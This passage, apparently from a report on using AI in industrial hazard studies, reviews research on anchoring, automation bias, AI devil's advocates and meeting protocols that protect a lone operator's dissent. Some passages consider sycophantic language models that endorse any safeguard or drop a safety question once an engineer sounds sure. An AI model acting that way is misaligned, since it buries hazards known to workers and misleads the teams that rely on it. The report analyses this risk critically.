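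| Reverse anchoring, ρ_rev | Share of hazards found | Gain over the person alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the AI explores freely) | 0.918 | 0.068 |
| 0.3 (Siddique's assumption) | 0.898 | 0.048 |
| 1 (the AI only follows) | 0.850 | 0 |

Language models do show a simpler kind of anchoring. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) reviews experiments in which numbers in the prompt shifted the estimates of several GPT models, even when those numbers had little relevance to the answer. Rewording the prompt helped only a little. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) reports that reasoning reduces the effect. These experiments concern numerical estimates, so we can't use them to estimate ρ_rev for hazard lists, but they are directly relevant to FMEA. A model given the team's occurrence score of 3 for the alarm may well return a score close to 3.

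In this formula, the worst a completely sycophantic model can do is add nothing. That is too kind, because the formula leaves out two effects that Siddique's own description of the arrangement includes. One is time pressure on the person's first analysis. If managers cut that time by 40 per cent, as in the drafting case, the person finds 0.6 × 0.85, or 51 per cent, and the total becomes

0.51 + 0.49 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.65 = 0.67

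That is slightly worse than the 0.68 for reviewing an AI draft. Most of the advantage of going first therefore comes from assuming that people get their full time.

The formula also omits lost confidence. Siddique says that people may still doubt findings the AI doesn't share when they revise their list, but the formula assumes they keep every one. Suppose the AI would back 65 per cent of the person's hazards, and the person keeps only 70 per cent of the others, again as in the drafting case. The person is left with 0.85 × (0.65 + 0.35 × 0.7), or 76 per cent. With the AI's additions the total is 81 per cent, below the 85 per cent the person started with.

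The bypass would be one of the hazards at risk, because a model given only the plant's documents might find no support for it. People may be more reluctant to delete a written entry than to leave out an unwritten one, so 70 per cent could be too pessimistic. Still, going first protects the operator's hazard only if the team keeps the entry when the AI's output doesn't mention it.

### Experiments with incomplete lists

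No published experiment appears to have given hazard analysts an AI draft and recorded what they stopped looking for. The closest is a 1978 experiment about a car that won't start, which Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein describe in *Facts vs. Fears* (1980). They showed students a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the causes of a failure into branches. The full tree had six branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, plus one for "all other problems". Some students saw a version with three of the six removed. Every student estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch they could see.

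If people had noticed what was missing, they would have moved the share of the removed branches into "all other problems". They moved only part of it:

| Who saw a tree with branches removed | "Other" should have been | "Other" was |
|---|---|---|
| Students (starter, ignition and mischief missing) | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students (battery, fuel and engine missing) | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics (starter, ignition and mischief missing) | 44.1% | 21.5% |

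The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. The mechanics did somewhat better than this suggests. With the same branches missing, they moved about 41 per cent of the missing share into "other", compared with about 16 per cent for the students. Only 29 mechanics took part, so the difference may be unreliable, but even these experts overlooked a lot. In a second study, people who saw an incomplete tree also thought the car was less likely to fail.

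*Fault Trees: Sensitivity of Estimated Failure Probabilities to Problem Representation* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 2012, a reprint of the original paper) also reports that splitting one branch into two made it seem more important. AI drafts that repeat a hazard may have the same effect. A worksheet with five versions of "level sensor fails" could make instrument faults look like the main danger at the tank and leave less attention for what people do there.

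Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for why people underestimate causes left off a fault tree: they can't easily think of unlisted causes, they are unsure which branch a cause belongs to, and they trust whoever drew the tree. The results mainly support the first, with the second also contributing. If AI drafts work the same way, warning a team that the draft may be incomplete would not be enough, because it wouldn't help them think of the missing causes.

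These experiments are the best evidence for Siddique's framing mechanism, but they tested a different task. Participants worked alone, dividing up percentages, and weren't asked to search for further causes. A good HAZOP leader asks the team to do that, and the operator has seen the bypass happen, so doesn't need to imagine it.

### Leaning on the machine

More research exists on automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem the machine did not flag. The team would make an error of commission by accepting a draft that calls the alarm adequate, and an error of omission by overlooking a bypass because no row mentions one.

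Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, reviews evidence relevant to nuclear safety, most of it from medicine and aviation, and acknowledges that direct evidence from nuclear review is limited. In one randomised study, clinicians diagnosed written cases with an AI's help. Accurate AI raised their accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while systematically biased AI lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 points when the AI also explained its answers. Across several studies, clinicians changed a correct answer to a wrong one after automated advice in 6 to 11 per cent of cases. Experts were also vulnerable, though less so than novices.

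In one experiment Stein cites, teams were no better than individuals at responding to irregularities that the automation had failed to flag. Having several people in a HAZOP may therefore offer less protection when they all start from the same automated list. However, the members of those teams were presumably watching the same displays, whereas the operator in a HAZOP has information that nobody else in the room has. Stein also reports that people made fewer errors of both kinds when they felt personally accountable for the outcome.

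The effort needed to correct a draft also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people did a labelling task with AI suggestions, some of them wrong. People were less likely to correct the wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work, or when they viewed AI favourably. The operator can approve the draft row for the solvent tank with no work, but adding the bypass means reopening the row and explaining how deliveries are really done.

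Research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool* found that people rely less on an AI when they have to decide before seeing its recommendation. This is the best experimental support for letting people go first. But deciding on a known question is different from filling in an empty worksheet row, where an operator first has to think of where a hazard might be, such as the loading bay.

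## Devil's advocates, human and AI

An operator who remembers the bypassed alarm still has to contradict the engineer to get it into the worksheet. A team can make this easier by appointing a devil's advocate, who, regardless of their own opinion, argues against the view the group is settling on. Process-safety consultants recommend the role for hazard teams, and researchers have started giving it to language models.

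Groups with a devil's advocate often do better than groups that only seek agreement. But the team will change the row about the alarm only if someone mentions the bypass, and an advocate who has never worked at the loading bay doesn't know about it. The advocate would have to help the person who does know to bring it up.

### The advice to hazard teams

Primatech's *PHA Team Member Roles That May Be Overlooked* suggests designating a devil's advocate because hazard studies rely on subjective judgement. The advocate should challenge members' views, push the team to look for contrary as well as supporting evidence, and point out how a situation differs from familiar ones. For the solvent tank, the advocate might ask what would show that the alarm doesn't work during a delivery.

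Baybutt (2015), a Primatech specialist, gives similar advice in the conference talk *Psychology of Decision Making in PHA*. The talk lists several ways to counter bias, including using a devil's advocate and creating an environment where people seek and respect dissenting views. Baybutt also warns that a facilitator's suggestions can anchor the team, so facilitators should hold back their opinions until the members have given theirs. An AI commentator that endorses the engineer's view before the operator has spoken goes against this advice.

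Neither source cites a test of the role in a HAZOP or FMEA, so the case for it depends on research in other settings.

Some of Primatech's other suggestions may suit the tank example better. It recommends an independent senior engineer who has never worked with the process and can question assumptions that everyone else shares. Such a person could sincerely ask whether anybody ever switches the alarm off. Primatech also sees a case for including more than one person from the same discipline, since they may do the job differently. With a second operator in the room, more than one person might know about the bypass.

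### Groups with an assigned critic

Much of the early research concerned business strategy and compared groups that sought consensus with groups that used a devil's advocate or a related method, dialectical inquiry. A devil's advocate only has to attack a proposal. In dialectical inquiry, one side makes a proposal, the other builds a rival one from opposing assumptions, and the two sides debate. In the tank example, a devil's advocate would make the engineer defend the alarm. In dialectical inquiry, part of the team would write the most convincing account it could of how the tank overflows despite the alarm.

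In 1986 Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared dialectical inquiry, devil's advocacy and consensus in a laboratory. The first two, which are based on conflict, led to better recommendations and assumptions than consensus did, and dialectical inquiry brought out better assumptions than devil's advocacy. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and more willing to keep working together.

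To find the reason, Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, compared each group's work with the average of its members' work. Groups that used either conflict method did significantly better than their average member, while consensus groups did not. This suggests that structured disagreement helps a group use its members' abilities. But beating the average member is a low standard for a hazard team. If one person in five can see what is wrong with the alarm, the team could meet that standard over the whole study and still get that row wrong.

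Schwenk's 1990 review also favoured devil's advocacy. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), it found that individuals exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than those who were not. Valacich and Schwenk, in a paper on groups that meet in person or by computer, describe past research as favouring both conflict methods over unchallenged expert advice. Such advice is close to the situation in the tank example, where an expert has given an opinion and the others are about to accept it. But an individual who weighs up a critique alone has no colleagues to contradict, so Schwenk's result is weak evidence about speaking up in a meeting.

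The results also depend on the task. *The Boundaries Extended* (1991) reports two experiments in which business students and experienced managers played a management game. Dialectical inquiry left them better placed for the long term than devil's advocacy or consensus did, and they were more satisfied with it, contrary to earlier experiments. A critic who has to offer a rival account may therefore be more useful than one who only finds fault.

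A critic of a business plan can usually find grounds for an objection in the plan itself. But the documents for the solvent tank omit the bypass, so even a very good critic might question the alarm's wiring, test schedule and set point without identifying the real problem.

### Why people discount a role

Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist who studies dissent, has compared devil's advocates with people who really disagree. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which both made identical arguments. Participants considered a compensation case and read views that they thought were other people's but that the researchers had written in advance. On the first ballot, each participant learned that two others also favoured low compensation. A third, person B, either agreed or argued for high compensation. When B dissented, this appeared to be either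 B's true opinion or a role the experimenter had assigned.

Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. The researchers counted the thoughts and separated participants' own ideas from paraphrases of what they had read. Because the sincere and the assigned dissenter used the same words, any difference in the lists had to come from what participants believed about B.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, summarise the earlier finding that a devil's advocate mostly led people to think of more support for the view they already held, instead of new possibilities. They tested whether this happened because nobody knew what the advocate really thought, by comparing a sincere dissenter with three kinds of advocate: one whose real opinion was unknown, one known to believe the assigned position, and one known to reject it. People produced more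 and better solutions with the sincere dissenter than with any of the advocates, even the one known to believe the assigned position.

In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth explains that you can't really argue with someone who is pretending. A sincere opponent can answer back and may turn out to be right, which gives people a reason to re-examine their own view.

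A devil's advocate's objections can also be weaker evidence than a colleague's sincere ones. Suppose a colleague objects to 80 per cent of inadequate safeguards and 20 per cent of adequate ones. An objection from that colleague multiplies the odds that the safeguard is inadequate by four, before anyone has heard the argument. An objection from a devil's advocate who objects to every safeguard doesn't change the odds, so the team can learn only from the argument. An endorsement from a completely sycophantic model doesn't change them either, because the model endorses adequate and inadequate safeguards alike.

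*Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) tested both genuine disagreement and devil's advocacy in three-person groups, using 201 employees and managers from businesses and public organisations. It examined whether the groups looked mainly for information that supported their preferred option. Genuine disagreement led to a more balanced search than a devil's advocate did. Searching for information is closer to what a hazard team does than listing thoughts is, because the team also has to decide where to look.

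*Group decision making in hidden profile situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) studied 135 groups choosing among four job candidates and found that real differences of opinion helped even when everyone had started with a wrong answer. A company can't assign people a real difference of opinion, but it can choose HAZOP participants who are likely to hold different views, such as Primatech's outside engineer.

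These findings don't settle whether a devil's advocate would help the operator speak. In the experiment with person B, the researchers measured how dissent affected the thinking of participants in the majority, whereas the operator is a silent member of the minority. Nemeth says in the same interview that a challenge to the majority "actually liberates people" even when the challenger is wrong, which fits Asch's results. An advocate might therefore free the operator to speak without changing the engineer's mind.

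The liberating effect could be weaker when everyone knows the dissenter is playing a role. Asch's participants had no reason to doubt that their ally meant what he said. If the advocate questions the alarm because it is their turn to do so, the operator may still believe everyone else accepts it.

An advocate could also make it harder for others to object. Suppose the advocate asks, "What if the alarm fails?" and the engineer replies that technicians test it every month. The row now seems to have survived a challenge, and the engineer has an answer ready for the next one. The facilitator may be less patient with an operator who raises the subject again. This is an inference from Nemeth's finding that assigned dissent can strengthen people's existing views. The experiments did not include a second objector.

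### A model that interrupts early agreement

Córdova and colleagues gave part of the advocate's job to a language model. In their hidden-profile experiment, its help raised the share of groups that chose the best job candidate from 33 to 57 per cent. The model could also summarise the discussion or prompt a quiet member, so the meaning of the result depends on how it chose among these three actions.

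A program checked the chat every ten seconds. If anyone had posted, GPT-5 scored each type of intervention from 0 to 100 for how helpful it would be at that moment. Devil's advocacy scored higher when members agreed quickly without exploring alternatives or raising objections, and lower when they were already disagreeing, when the discussion had just begun, or when the model had recently played the role.

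The model wrote a message only if the highest score was above 70, using the type that scored highest and fewer than 75 words. For example, with scores of 40 for a summary, 65 for a nudge and 85 for devil's advocacy, it would challenge the group. If someone posted while the model was writing, the program discarded the message and started again with the new conversation.

As devil's advocate, the model named the group's favourite, picked a rival and gave strong factual reasons to prefer it. Some groups saw these messages together, while in others each member had a private version of the facilitator.

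| | Private messages | Messages to the whole group |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who saw a summary | 98% | 100% |
| Participants who saw a nudge | 22% | 59% |
| Participants who saw devil's advocacy | 56% | 76% |
| Groups that chose correctly | 57% | 57% |

No group received devil's advocacy alone, so the experiment can't show how much it contributed. Comparing the groups that saw it with those that didn't wouldn't solve the problem, because the model challenged groups that agreed early, and those groups might have done worse than others even if the model hadn't challenged them. Nearly everybody also received summaries, which could have produced much of the improvement by themselves.

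Members of the assisted groups also expressed more agreement, although the intervention was meant to interrupt it. After adjusting for the total number of messages, they sent 57 per cent more messages agreeing on a candidate when the model wrote privately, and 59 per cent more when it wrote to the group. The odds of a unanimous vote were more than four times as high as without the model.

The paper's supplementary data allow a rough estimate of how much better sharing contributed. For each group, Córdova and colleagues counted the members who had enough information by the end to see that the best candidate was best:

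| Members who could identify the best candidate | Unassisted groups that chose correctly | Groups with a shared facilitator that chose correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 8 | 3 of 5 |
| One | 5 of 20 | 7 of 18 |
| Two | 0 of 3 | 3 of 4 |
| All three | 9 of 15 | 13 of 19 |

Suppose the groups with a shared facilitator had kept their better information but used it only as well as the unassisted groups did. The expected number of correct choices would be:

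5 × 1/8 + 18 × 5/20 + 4 × 0/3 + 19 × 9/15 = 16.5

That is barely more than the 15 correct choices in unassisted groups, and far fewer than the 26 in assisted groups. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from how groups reached a decision, not from how much they disclosed. Some of the numbers are very small, so this estimate is rough.

For the operator, disclosure matters most. Even when the model wrote to the whole group, members mentioned only 2.3 of the six facts about the best candidate that were each known to a single person.

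The task also made the advocate's job easier than it would be in a HAZOP. There were only three candidates, so if a group was settling on a wrong one, a rival picked at random would be right half the time. A hazard team has no such shortlist of things that might be wrong with an alarm. The members also started with different favourites, one of which was correct, so the groups had some genuine disagreement to work with. When the model comments on the solvent tank, by contrast, only the engineer has given a view.

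A plant could easily reproduce one of the model's advantages. The model's instructions listed the subjects on which each person had private information, such as teaching or funding, but not the ratings. A plant could tell its model that the operator knows about deliveries and the technician knows about repairs. The model could then direct a question about transfers to the right person without knowing the answer.

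The trigger would need to change because it responds to any agreement. If the operator persuaded everyone that the bypass was dangerous, the same rule could prompt the model to argue that the alarm was adequate. A hazard team would probably want the model to challenge a decision to take no action more readily than a decision to add a safeguard. The model would also have to handle silence. In a text chat, people who agree tend to type something, but in a meeting room the facilitator may take silence for agreement.

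### Passing on a junior's objection

The experiment by Lee and colleagues is closer to the operator's position because it included differences in power. Its 96 Korean participants worked in 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The seniors believed they would decide whether the junior got a bonus. Each group discussed two workplace decisions, such as whom to promote to team leader, for 20 minutes each. The instructions led seniors to favour a safe option and juniors a bold one, so the junior usually began in the minority.

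Every group held one discussion without AI and one with it. In 12 groups, the AI posted a counterargument after about every eight messages. In the other 12, it also let the junior send it private messages, which it rephrased and posted as its own opinion. Seniors knew that an AI was taking part but not that it might be speaking for the junior.

| Juniors' average | No AI | AI counterarguments | AI counterarguments and relayed views |
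|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable expressing opinions (1 to 7) | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Felt marginalised (1 to 7) | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfied with the process (1 to 7) | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Felt they had influenced the outcome (1 to 7) | 3.54 | 4.08 | 2.42 |
| Messages sent | 15.0 | 13.5 | 15.2 |
| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |

Juniors were more satisfied when the AI raised its own counterarguments, and some said in interviews that it made the atmosphere more flexible or made them stand out less. But when the AI relayed juniors' views, it significantly lowered their psychological safety, which Lee and colleagues measured with the question about comfort in the first row. They also report that relaying increased participation, but juniors wrote longer text without sending more messages than before, and the increase in length was no longer significant after correction for multiple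 comparisons.

Two earlier papers do not add independent support. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) is evidently an early report of half the same experiment. Its 12 groups' psychological-safety scores with the AI match those of the counterargument groups in the larger study, down to the standard deviations, and some of the interview quotations recur. *Amplifying Minority Voices* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes the relaying system but does not report testing it on anyone.

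The early report does make the later one easier to interpret. It gives the juniors in the counterargument groups an average comfort score of 3.67 without AI. Since the average for all 24 juniors was 4.25, the other 12 must have averaged:

2 × 4.25 − 3.67 = 4.83

Juniors' average comfort rose slightly with the counterarguments, from 3.67 to 4.08, but the rise was not statistically significant. With relaying, it fell from 4.83 to 3.17. The difference between the two systems is larger than it appears in the table, although each average comes from only 12 juniors answering a single question.

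Seniors' reactions probably explain much of the fall. One told the researchers, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Juniors lost nothing when seniors ignored the AI's own counterarguments, but when seniors ignored a relayed message, the junior who sent it watched the group dismiss their opinion and could not defend it without giving up their anonymity. Juniors also had to follow two conversations at once and wait up to eight messages before the AI posted their point. A HAZOP team might have finished the row by then.

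Relaying also removes the best reason to believe the operator. "I've seen people bypass that alarm" is testimony from someone who works at the loading bay. "Might someone bypass the alarm?" from an AI that questions everything is one more hypothetical. Suppose the AI posts nine objections of its own for every one it relays, and that 10 per cent of its own objections are sound, compared with 80 per cent of the operator's. If nobody can tell them apart, the chance that any given objection is sound is:

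0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.17

The team would reasonably pay much less attention to the operator's point than if the operator had made it openly. These numbers are invented, but the loss follows from mixing a reliable source with an unreliable one.

Anonymity would be hard to maintain on a real site, because everyone would probably know that the AI could relay private messages. The more a hazard depends on one person's experience, the more easily the team could trace it to them. For example, if the AI described how drivers and operators handle the alarm during deliveries, the team could easily guess who had told it.

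Relaying might work better in a hazard study than in this experiment. The juniors were passing on a preference for a bolder choice, which had no correct answer, whereas the operator has a fact that others can check by visiting the loading bay, whoever mentioned it. A facilitator who has to resolve every entry might also be less likely to ignore a relayed hazard than the seniors were to ignore an opinion about a promotion.

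The study can't show whether either system improved decisions. About 80 per cent of the groups' final choices matched what the seniors preferred. Lee and colleagues also did not compare the AI with a second human junior, so the experiment doesn't show whether a human ally would have helped more.

### When an AI's objection helps the operator

An AI is most likely to help when it raises a question that the operator can answer in their own name. By asking "Does this alarm always stay in service during deliveries?", the AI makes the subject legitimate without claiming to know the answer. The operator can respond to the question instead of contradicting the engineer, and the team hears the answer from the person with first-hand experience. No experiment has tested this wording in a hazard meeting, but it combines what seems useful in both studies, since Córdova's model prompted quiet members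 and Lee's counterarguments took the form of questions.

The AI's tone matters too. In the experiment by Yan and colleagues, a blunt contrarian AI made people feel less safe, at least when they were inventing a film plot. Lee's polite AI did not measurably do so. But an AI can also be too polite to be credible. Lee's system had instructions to begin each counterargument by agreeing with the others, and seniors noticed that its position shifted with the group's.

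A sycophantic model would be particularly bad at this role. It might ask about the alarm, hear from the engineer that the procedure forbids bypassing it, and reply that this resolves the concern. The operator would then have to reopen a question the model had withdrawn, without an ally, like the participants in Asch's experiments whose partner joined the majority. The model should therefore leave the question open until someone with direct knowledge has answered it, however confident the engineer sounds.

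An AI begins to replace human dissent when the team treats its challenges as sufficient. A facilitator who sees an AI-generated challenge on every row may stop asking whether anyone has doubts. Lee and colleagues suggest requiring a short reply from each member before the group closes a decision, so that people can't scroll past the AI's point. In the tank example, this would give the operator a turn to speak, but it would not help if the replies became a formality.

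A team could quickly start ignoring the AI if it objects too often. In the early report by Lee and colleagues, one senior participant found the AI devil's advocate a useful trigger at first but increasingly ignored it, even though the discussion lasted only 20 minutes. An AI that questioned every row of the North Sea HAZOP that Turner timed would have raised 201 objections in two days. By the time the team reached the solvent tank, they might answer even a good question automatically. They might then treat the operator's own objection the same way if it sounded like another of the AI's.

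Relaying an objection makes most sense when the person would otherwise stay silent. Lee and colleagues think it might still be worthwhile in strongly hierarchical organisations where open dissent risks severe punishment. They recommend letting the sender edit and approve the wording and choose when the message appears. The operator could then keep the important detail that people often bypass the alarm during transfers, which might otherwise be softened into a general question about reliability.

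## Meeting protocols that protect dissent, and how to test them

The operator would need an ally less if they had written down the bypass before the engineer called the alarm adequate, because there would have been no view to contradict yet. Several established methods work this way, using independent elicitation, which means collecting each person's ideas or estimates separately before any discussion. Experiments on other kinds of groups support these methods fairly well. Some hazard teams already use parts of these methods, though mostly to score hazards and seldom to find them.

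### Why people produce more ideas apart

Alex Osborn, who popularised brainstorming, claimed in 1957 that the average person can think up twice as many ideas with a group as alone. Researchers tested this by comparing real groups with "nominal groups", whose members work alone. They combined the members' lists and counted repeated ideas once. *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) lists 22 such comparisons. The real groups produced fewer ideas in 18 of them. The other four, which all used groups of two, found no difference.

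Group members might hold back because they expect others to do the work, because they fear criticism, or because only one person can speak at a time. Diehl and Stroebe isolated the third cause in an experiment with 60 psychology students, who worked in groups of four on how to reduce unemployment in Germany. Some groups sat together. In others, each person sat in a separate room with a panel of lights that showed when someone else was talking, and some of these people had to wait until the lights were off before speaking.

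| How the four people worked | Different ideas in 15 minutes |
|---|---|
| Together in one room | 55.7 |
| Apart, waiting for a turn, able to hear one another | 37.7 |
| Apart, waiting for a turn, unable to hear one another | 45.7 |
| Apart, free to ignore the lights | 102.7 |
| Apart, with no lights | 106.0 |

Waiting for a turn cut the number of ideas by half or more, even when people couldn't hear each other. They hadn't run out of time, since talk filled only 73 per cent of the session in the groups that sat together. Each figure comes from just three sets of four people, but the difference between waiting and not waiting was statistically significant.

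Fear of judgement also reduced the number of ideas in another of their experiments, where people working alone produced about 47 per topic normally and about 26 when they expected judges or fellow students to assess them. Diehl and Stroebe still thought it a minor cause of the loss in groups, partly because brainstorming rules forbid criticism. A HAZOP team has to criticise its members' proposals, so fear may matter more there.

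Mullen, Johnson and Salas (1991), in *Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups*, pooled earlier studies and found that groups produced fewer and worse ideas than the same number of people working alone. The loss was greater in larger groups and when people spoke their ideas instead of writing them down. A hazard team of eight people who take turns speaking has both disadvantages.

These results support private writing for getting a longer list of hazards. They are weaker evidence that it reveals a hazard only one person knows of, because nobody in the experiments had special knowledge. Deutsch and Gerard's line-judging experiment is closer to the operator's case, because people there conformed less once they had written down an answer.

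### Methods that collect views first

As McMillan, King and Tully (2016) describe the nominal group technique in *How to use the nominal group and Delphi techniques*, participants first write down their ideas in silence for up to 20 minutes. They then take turns reading out one idea at a time, and the facilitator records each idea word for word without discussion. When nobody has more to add, the group clarifies the ideas and may merge similar ones. Finally, each person privately ranks a few favourites, commonly five, and the facilitator adds up the scores. The process takes 40 to 70 minutes per question, according to *MycoKey Round Table Discussions of Future Directions in Research*.

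A hazard team should not use the final ranking to decide which hazards to keep. Suppose six people each choose five hazards and give them 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. If the operator puts the bypass first and nobody else chooses it, it gets 5 of the 90 points. A team that kept only its top few hazards would probably drop it. Even slight negativity can also significantly influence the result, according to Burton (1987) in *The Acute Susceptibility of Nominal Grouping to Negativity*.

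Reading ideas aloud also shows who wrote them. McMillan and colleagues warn that people with less power may feel unable to contradict someone with more, and researchers usually address this by holding separate meetings for people of similar status. A HAZOP needs engineers and operators in the same room, so separate meetings would suit only the writing stage.

Delphi, which the Rand Corporation developed in 1953, replaces the meeting with questionnaires. Panel members rate a set of statements and add comments. In the next round, they see their own earlier ratings, the panel's median and a selection of the comments, then rate again. Nobody learns who gave which answer. The review *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999) found that Delphi beat ordinary discussion groups in five studies, tied with them in two and lost to them in one. Delphi had no consistent advantage over other structured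 methods, although *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* cites several studies that found the nominal group technique less accurate than Delphi.

Two rounds of Delphi can take 30 days or more. That might suit a company comparing the same process at several sites, but a HAZOP team would have finished long before then. One common rule for identifying disagreement would also miss an operator who dissents alone on a team of six, because it requires at least a third of the panel to rate a statement at the opposite end of the scale from everyone else.

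The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) keeps estimates anonymous, as Delphi does, but lets people talk. Each person investigates a question alone and gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best estimate, and their confidence that the truth lies within that range. Everyone then sees the estimates without names and discusses why they differ. Each person privately estimates again, and the organiser averages these second estimates, so the group doesn't have to agree.

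*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) reports a study in which 76 people estimated future conditions on the Great Barrier Reef, such as the density of a coral-eating starfish. The researchers later checked 13 of the 14 estimates against measurements. Of the 44 people who changed a best estimate after the discussion, 36 became more accurate overall. Six of the eight groups also improved, though only slightly. One participant realised during the discussion that their starfish density of 60 was a mistake and changed it to 0.6, much closer to the true figure of 0.14.

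The study had no control group, so participants might have improved just by thinking again. It took five weeks, and 24 per cent of participants dropped out between rounds. But neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted who would be accurate, which is useful to know for a hazard team with a confident senior member.

In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, Wintle, Smith and colleagues (2023) ran IDEA face to face. Five groups of five people predicted whether 25 published findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies, and were right 84 per cent of the time. They spent about 15 minutes working privately and 15 discussing each finding. At that pace, the 201 rows of the North Sea HAZOP that Turner timed would take about 100 hours instead of two days, so a hazard team could use the full method only for selected scenarios.

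IDEA can also collect ideas instead of numbers. In *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* and *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security*, participants submitted emerging issues themselves, scored the combined list privately, discussed it and scored it again. The organisers avoided seeking consensus so that peer pressure would not distort people's judgements.

In a pre-mortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein popularised in 2007, the leader changes the question that people answer alone, asking them to imagine that a plan has already failed and to write down why. For the solvent tank, the question might be, "It is next March and the tank has overflowed during a delivery. What happened?" The operator can explain an overflow without saying that the engineer is wrong. In 1989 Mitchell, Russo and Pennington found that people gave more reasons for an event when they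 treated it as certain than when they treated it as only possible. That supports the wording of the question, but more reasons are not necessarily better ones, and the participants were not looking for industrial hazards.

### Voting before and after discussion in real HAZOPs

A Canadian firm, Icarus-ORM, has used two rounds of voting in working HAZOPs. *The Influence of Cognitive and Motivational Biases While Establishing Consensus* (Kang, Sherwin and Tze, 2019) describes a series of studies at several petrochemical companies, with over 100 participants. The team voted on a scenario's severity and likelihood before discussing it in detail, then discussed the scenario and the votes, and voted again.

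Kang and colleagues compared participants by role (engineer, operator, project manager or facilitator) and by experience. They looked at "risk acceptance", or how severe a person thought a consequence was compared with the group's consensus, and "stubbornness", or how likely a person was to change their vote after the discussion. Their conference abstract gives no results for either. The work shows that real HAZOP teams can vote in two rounds, but not that voting makes their ratings more accurate.

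Stubbornness is also hard to interpret. An operator who refuses to lower a rating after seeing people bypass the alarm would count as stubborn, and so would an engineer who ignores what the operator says. To tell them apart, someone would have to look at their reasons or check the plant.

Tze, Grant and colleagues (2019) explain in *Overcoming Motivational Biases in Hazops* that companies are sometimes tempted to rate scenarios low enough to avoid paying for new safeguards. In their method, team members vote anonymously and must discuss the arguments for every rating, including those that only a minority chose. The researchers judge the method effective but present no data.

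They also think that tracking votes makes participants more accountable, which could conflict with anonymity. If a team has only one operator, a count of votes by role reveals how that person voted. The second poll also aims for consensus, so a facilitator would need to take care that it doesn't just pressure the last objector to give in.

The firm has since compared votes in HAZOPs for new projects with those in revalidations, the periodic updates of existing studies. Grant, King and colleagues (2020) warn in *Comparison of Perception of Risk between Capital Projects and Revalidation Projects* that revalidation teams may be complacent about risks and sometimes want to avoid change. An old worksheet that lists the alarm as adequate could influence a team much as an AI draft could.

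All of this voting concerns scenarios already on the worksheet. FMEA teams have often limited private work in the same way. At the British radiotherapy centre, for example, people privately scored the facilitator's list, and the failure modes missing from it came up only when the team met.

Some teams save time by discussing only the scores on which members differ. *Barrier-Oriented FWGM-Based Fuzzy-FMEA for Risk Assessment and Safety-Barrier Prioritization* describes a panel of three researchers, a laboratory safety specialist and a health specialist who did this for a process that spins fibres from solvents. This shortcut works only if somebody on the panel knows about the problem. If nobody knows that people bypass an alarm, the scores will agree and the panel will have no reason to discuss the bypassing.

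### A protocol for one HAZOP node

The following sequence combines the most useful parts of these methods, but nobody has tested it as a whole. In the table, "tested" means experiments have compared the step with an alternative in other kinds of groups, "inferred" means related evidence supports it, and "untested" means it rests on reasoning alone. The times are rough estimates of what each step would add to an ordinary HAZOP.

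| Step | Added time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone privately writes down hazards, causes and doubts about safeguards, before seeing an AI draft or an old worksheet | 10 minutes | Tested for the number of ideas |
| The scribe shows every entry, word for word and without names | 5 minutes | Inferred |
| The team works through the guide words with the list in view, and nobody merges or deletes an entry while anyone objects | None | Untested |
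| The model suggests only what the list may lack | 5 minutes | Inferred |
| People decide whether each safeguard is adequate, with no verdict from the model | None | Inferred |
| Everyone privately rates the important scenarios, hears the reasons for the highest and lowest ratings, and rates them again | 10 minutes | Tested for numerical estimates |
| The scribe records any unresolved objection, the reason for it, and who will check it | 5 minutes | Untested |

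At the solvent tank, the facilitator explains what the tank and its filling line should do, then asks what could go wrong and how an overflow might have happened. The engineer types that a tanker could bring too much solvent. The operator types, "People often bypass the high-level alarm during transfers." Nobody has called the alarm adequate yet, so the operator isn't disagreeing with anyone.

The scribe then puts both entries on the screen. *Development of a core outcome set for clinical trials* describes a similar procedure in health research, in which participants saw everyone's written answers without names, discussed them and voted anonymously. The study did not test the effect of anonymity, and anonymity would offer the operator little protection. Timing probably matters more than anonymity, because the bypass is on the list before the engineer has a position to defend. Each person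 could also keep a signed copy of their own entries, since signing an answer helped people stand by it in Deutsch and Gerard's experiment.

When the team reaches "more level", the entry about the bypass appears next to that row. The facilitator asks who has watched a delivery recently and whether the alarm was on. The operator can describe what happens, and the technician may have seen it too. The entry stays even if the engineer says the procedure forbids bypassing.

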